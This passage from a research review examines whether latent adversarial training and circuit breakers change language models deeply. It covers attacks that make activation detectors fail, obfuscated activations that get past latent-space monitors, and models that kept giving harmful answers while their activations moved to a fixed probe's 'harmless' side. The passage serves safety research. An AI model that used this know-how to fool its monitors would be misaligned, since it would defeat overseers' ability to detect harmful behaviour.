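The loss of performance on SQL is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument. If harmless-looking activations worked as well as the usual ones, evading the detectors would not reduce performance. The loss suggests that the activations the detectors respond to contribute to performance on difficult tasks. A defence that disrupts those activations could therefore make an attacker's results worse even when it fails to stop the attack. This evidence comes from one kind of task, so the loss may be smaller or larger on others.

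### When the detector fails but the model does not

A detector that computes a score from a model's activations fails if an attacker lowers that score without changing the model's output. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks on detectors that estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, using four models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and had to keep the answer the same.

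The researchers measured how well each detector ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The score, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a completely reversed ranking. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the score fell below 0.5 in 83 of 84 combinations of model, dataset and detector. The answers were the same throughout, so these failures are not evidence that the models had become better or worse at answering.

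Training the detectors against the attack produced none that were both informative and robust for any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The detectors were probes trained on the activations of frozen models. For one combination, the most lightly penalised probe scored 0.865 on unaltered pictures but 0.061 under attack. A stronger penalty raised the score under attack to 0.385 at best and lowered the score on unaltered pictures to 0.629.

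For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The first averages 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second averages 0.2 and −0.2. A probe that reads the first number has an AUROC of about 0.92. If the attacker can shift only that number, by 2 in either direction, the averages swap and the AUROC falls to 0.08. A probe that reads only the second number has an AUROC of 0.61 with or without the attack. Training the probe can change which number it reads, but it can't make the second number more informative.

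Training the whole network could in principle do that, and adversarial training of image classifiers does change the features that later layers use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues likewise attribute the trade-off to the frozen activations, but did not test end-to-end training. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about adding detectors to a finished model, but it is not evidence that LAT, which changes the model itself, must fail in the same way. Their probes also estimated whether an answer was correct, not whether it was harmful.

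The same study found that a detector can fail even if it never reads the answering model's activations. This detector was a second, separately trained model that judged the answers. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on unaltered pictures and 0.571 on pictures designed to fool the first model's own detectors. An attacker with full access to the second model lowered the AUROC to 0.287. This failure can't show that the first model's training was shallow, because the second model had no access to the first model's activations.

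There is also a theoretical reason to expect detectors to fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for attacks of size ε could build a robust classifier for attacks of size ε/2. Suppose a defence labels every normal picture correctly and, for any change up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the picture. Given a picture altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within a further ε/2 for a picture that the defence accepts, and returns the defence's label for it. The search always succeeds because the original is within range. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the label must be right.

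The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr showed that the reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The theorem concerns bounded changes to inputs, so it does not apply directly to jailbreaks, which have no such bound. It still suggests that detectors are usually easy to fool, so a fooled detector is weak evidence about the model it monitors.

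### If many activations serve one behaviour

The argument that the changes are shallow is strongest if many different activations can lead to the same behaviour, because training that moves or guards some of them would then leave the others available. The change would be shallow in the sense of narrow, though not necessarily small or easy to reverse. The 2024 version of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* directly supports the premise, reporting that obfuscated activations appear to be widespread. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several independent directions that can control refusal.

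Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. A steering vector v is a vector that researchers add to a model's activation to change its behaviour, such as making it more polite. For a small addition of strength α, the scores for the next token change by approximately

**α · J · v,**

where J is the matrix that describes how the later layers respond to small changes in the activation. If J · v₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) produce the same output.

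Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B only partly support this. Adding random vectors perpendicular to v had little effect on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Trait scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But in a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama. So the outputs changed considerably even when the trait did not. The study also didn't test harmful behaviour.

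In theory, training could lower the circuit-breaker loss by changing activations only in directions that later layers don't use. Suppose the original activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4, 0) and training changes it to (3, 4, 50). The cosine similarity is only about 0.1, so the loss is close to its minimum, even though the first two numbers haven't changed. If the later layers didn't use the third number, the model could still produce the harmful answer. Real transformers rescale an activation before each layer uses it, which would shrink the first two numbers about tenfold and probably disrupt the answer. Circuit breakers also stop most ordinary jailbreaks, so they can't be changing only directions that later layers don't use.

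*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had been disabled and a version of Mistral-7B that had never learned to refuse. At each training step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harmfulness, and an update to the model moved those activations to the side that the probe classified as harmless. A second loss term discouraged changes on ordinary conversations.

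When the probe stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers, with an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without the behaviour changing, as we would expect if the changes were shallow. But when the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful answers became much less common. Disabling refusal a second time then changed the harmfulness score by only −0.03 to +0.07, whereas disabling refusal in the standard Llama-3 raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76.

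Moving activations away from a fixed boundary can therefore leave a behaviour intact, but training against a boundary that is updated as the model changes can change the behaviour. LAT is more like the updated probe, because its attacker searches for a new perturbation at each step. Circuit breakers are more like the fixed probe, because they always compare the model with its original activations. However, their loss constrains the direction of the whole activation rather than a single probe score, so it is much harder to satisfy without changing the behaviour.

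New linear probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text after this training. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. This doesn't mean the change is shallow, because a model needs to recognise harmful text to avoid producing it.

### Do harmless-looking activations come with harmless output?

An analogy with image classifiers offers another way to judge depth, although none of these studies makes the comparison. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes how a large perturbation that changes a robust classifier's answer can also change what people see in the picture. If LAT or circuit breakers had a similar effect, making a model's activations look harmless should also make its output harmless, but obfuscated activations show that this isn't generally true.

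The image result has exceptions too. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people often saw something other than the attacker's target category. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* started from random noise and altered it until each classifier was confident of a class. Most results still looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, and only for the classes whose pictures varied in the fewest dimensions. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for altered pictures that a network responds to in the same way, and people recognised the pictures from robust networks better than those from ordinary ones. The difference between robust and ordinary image classifiers is therefore real but a matter of degree.

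Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on models trained with LAT or circuit breakers. In the closest experiment on text, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, 2025) trained a three-layer model on children's stories, both to predict the next token and to recover the input tokens from the gradients at their embeddings. They then used GCG to search for strings that made a given continuation more likely than the original text did.

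In the version that recovered its input best, the attack's success rate fell from 95.9% to 82.8%, but the successful strings were still gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a separate language model predicts a text, averaged about 10,900 for this version and 17,300 for the ordinary one, compared with about 44 for the original text. Gabrielli and colleagues could not explain why another version lowered the success rate to 0.8%. GCG relies on gradients, so the training may have made the gradients less useful to the attack without making the model more robust.

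The models trained against updated probes come closer to the image result. In one example, a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, and the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Both its activations and its answer had become harmless, whereas with fixed probes only the activations had moved to the harmless side. But many of the other answers were empty or garbled, especially in Mistral, so the output was often harmless only because it was useless. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to make the activations look harmless while keeping the output harmful, and LAT and circuit breakers did poorly against such attacks.
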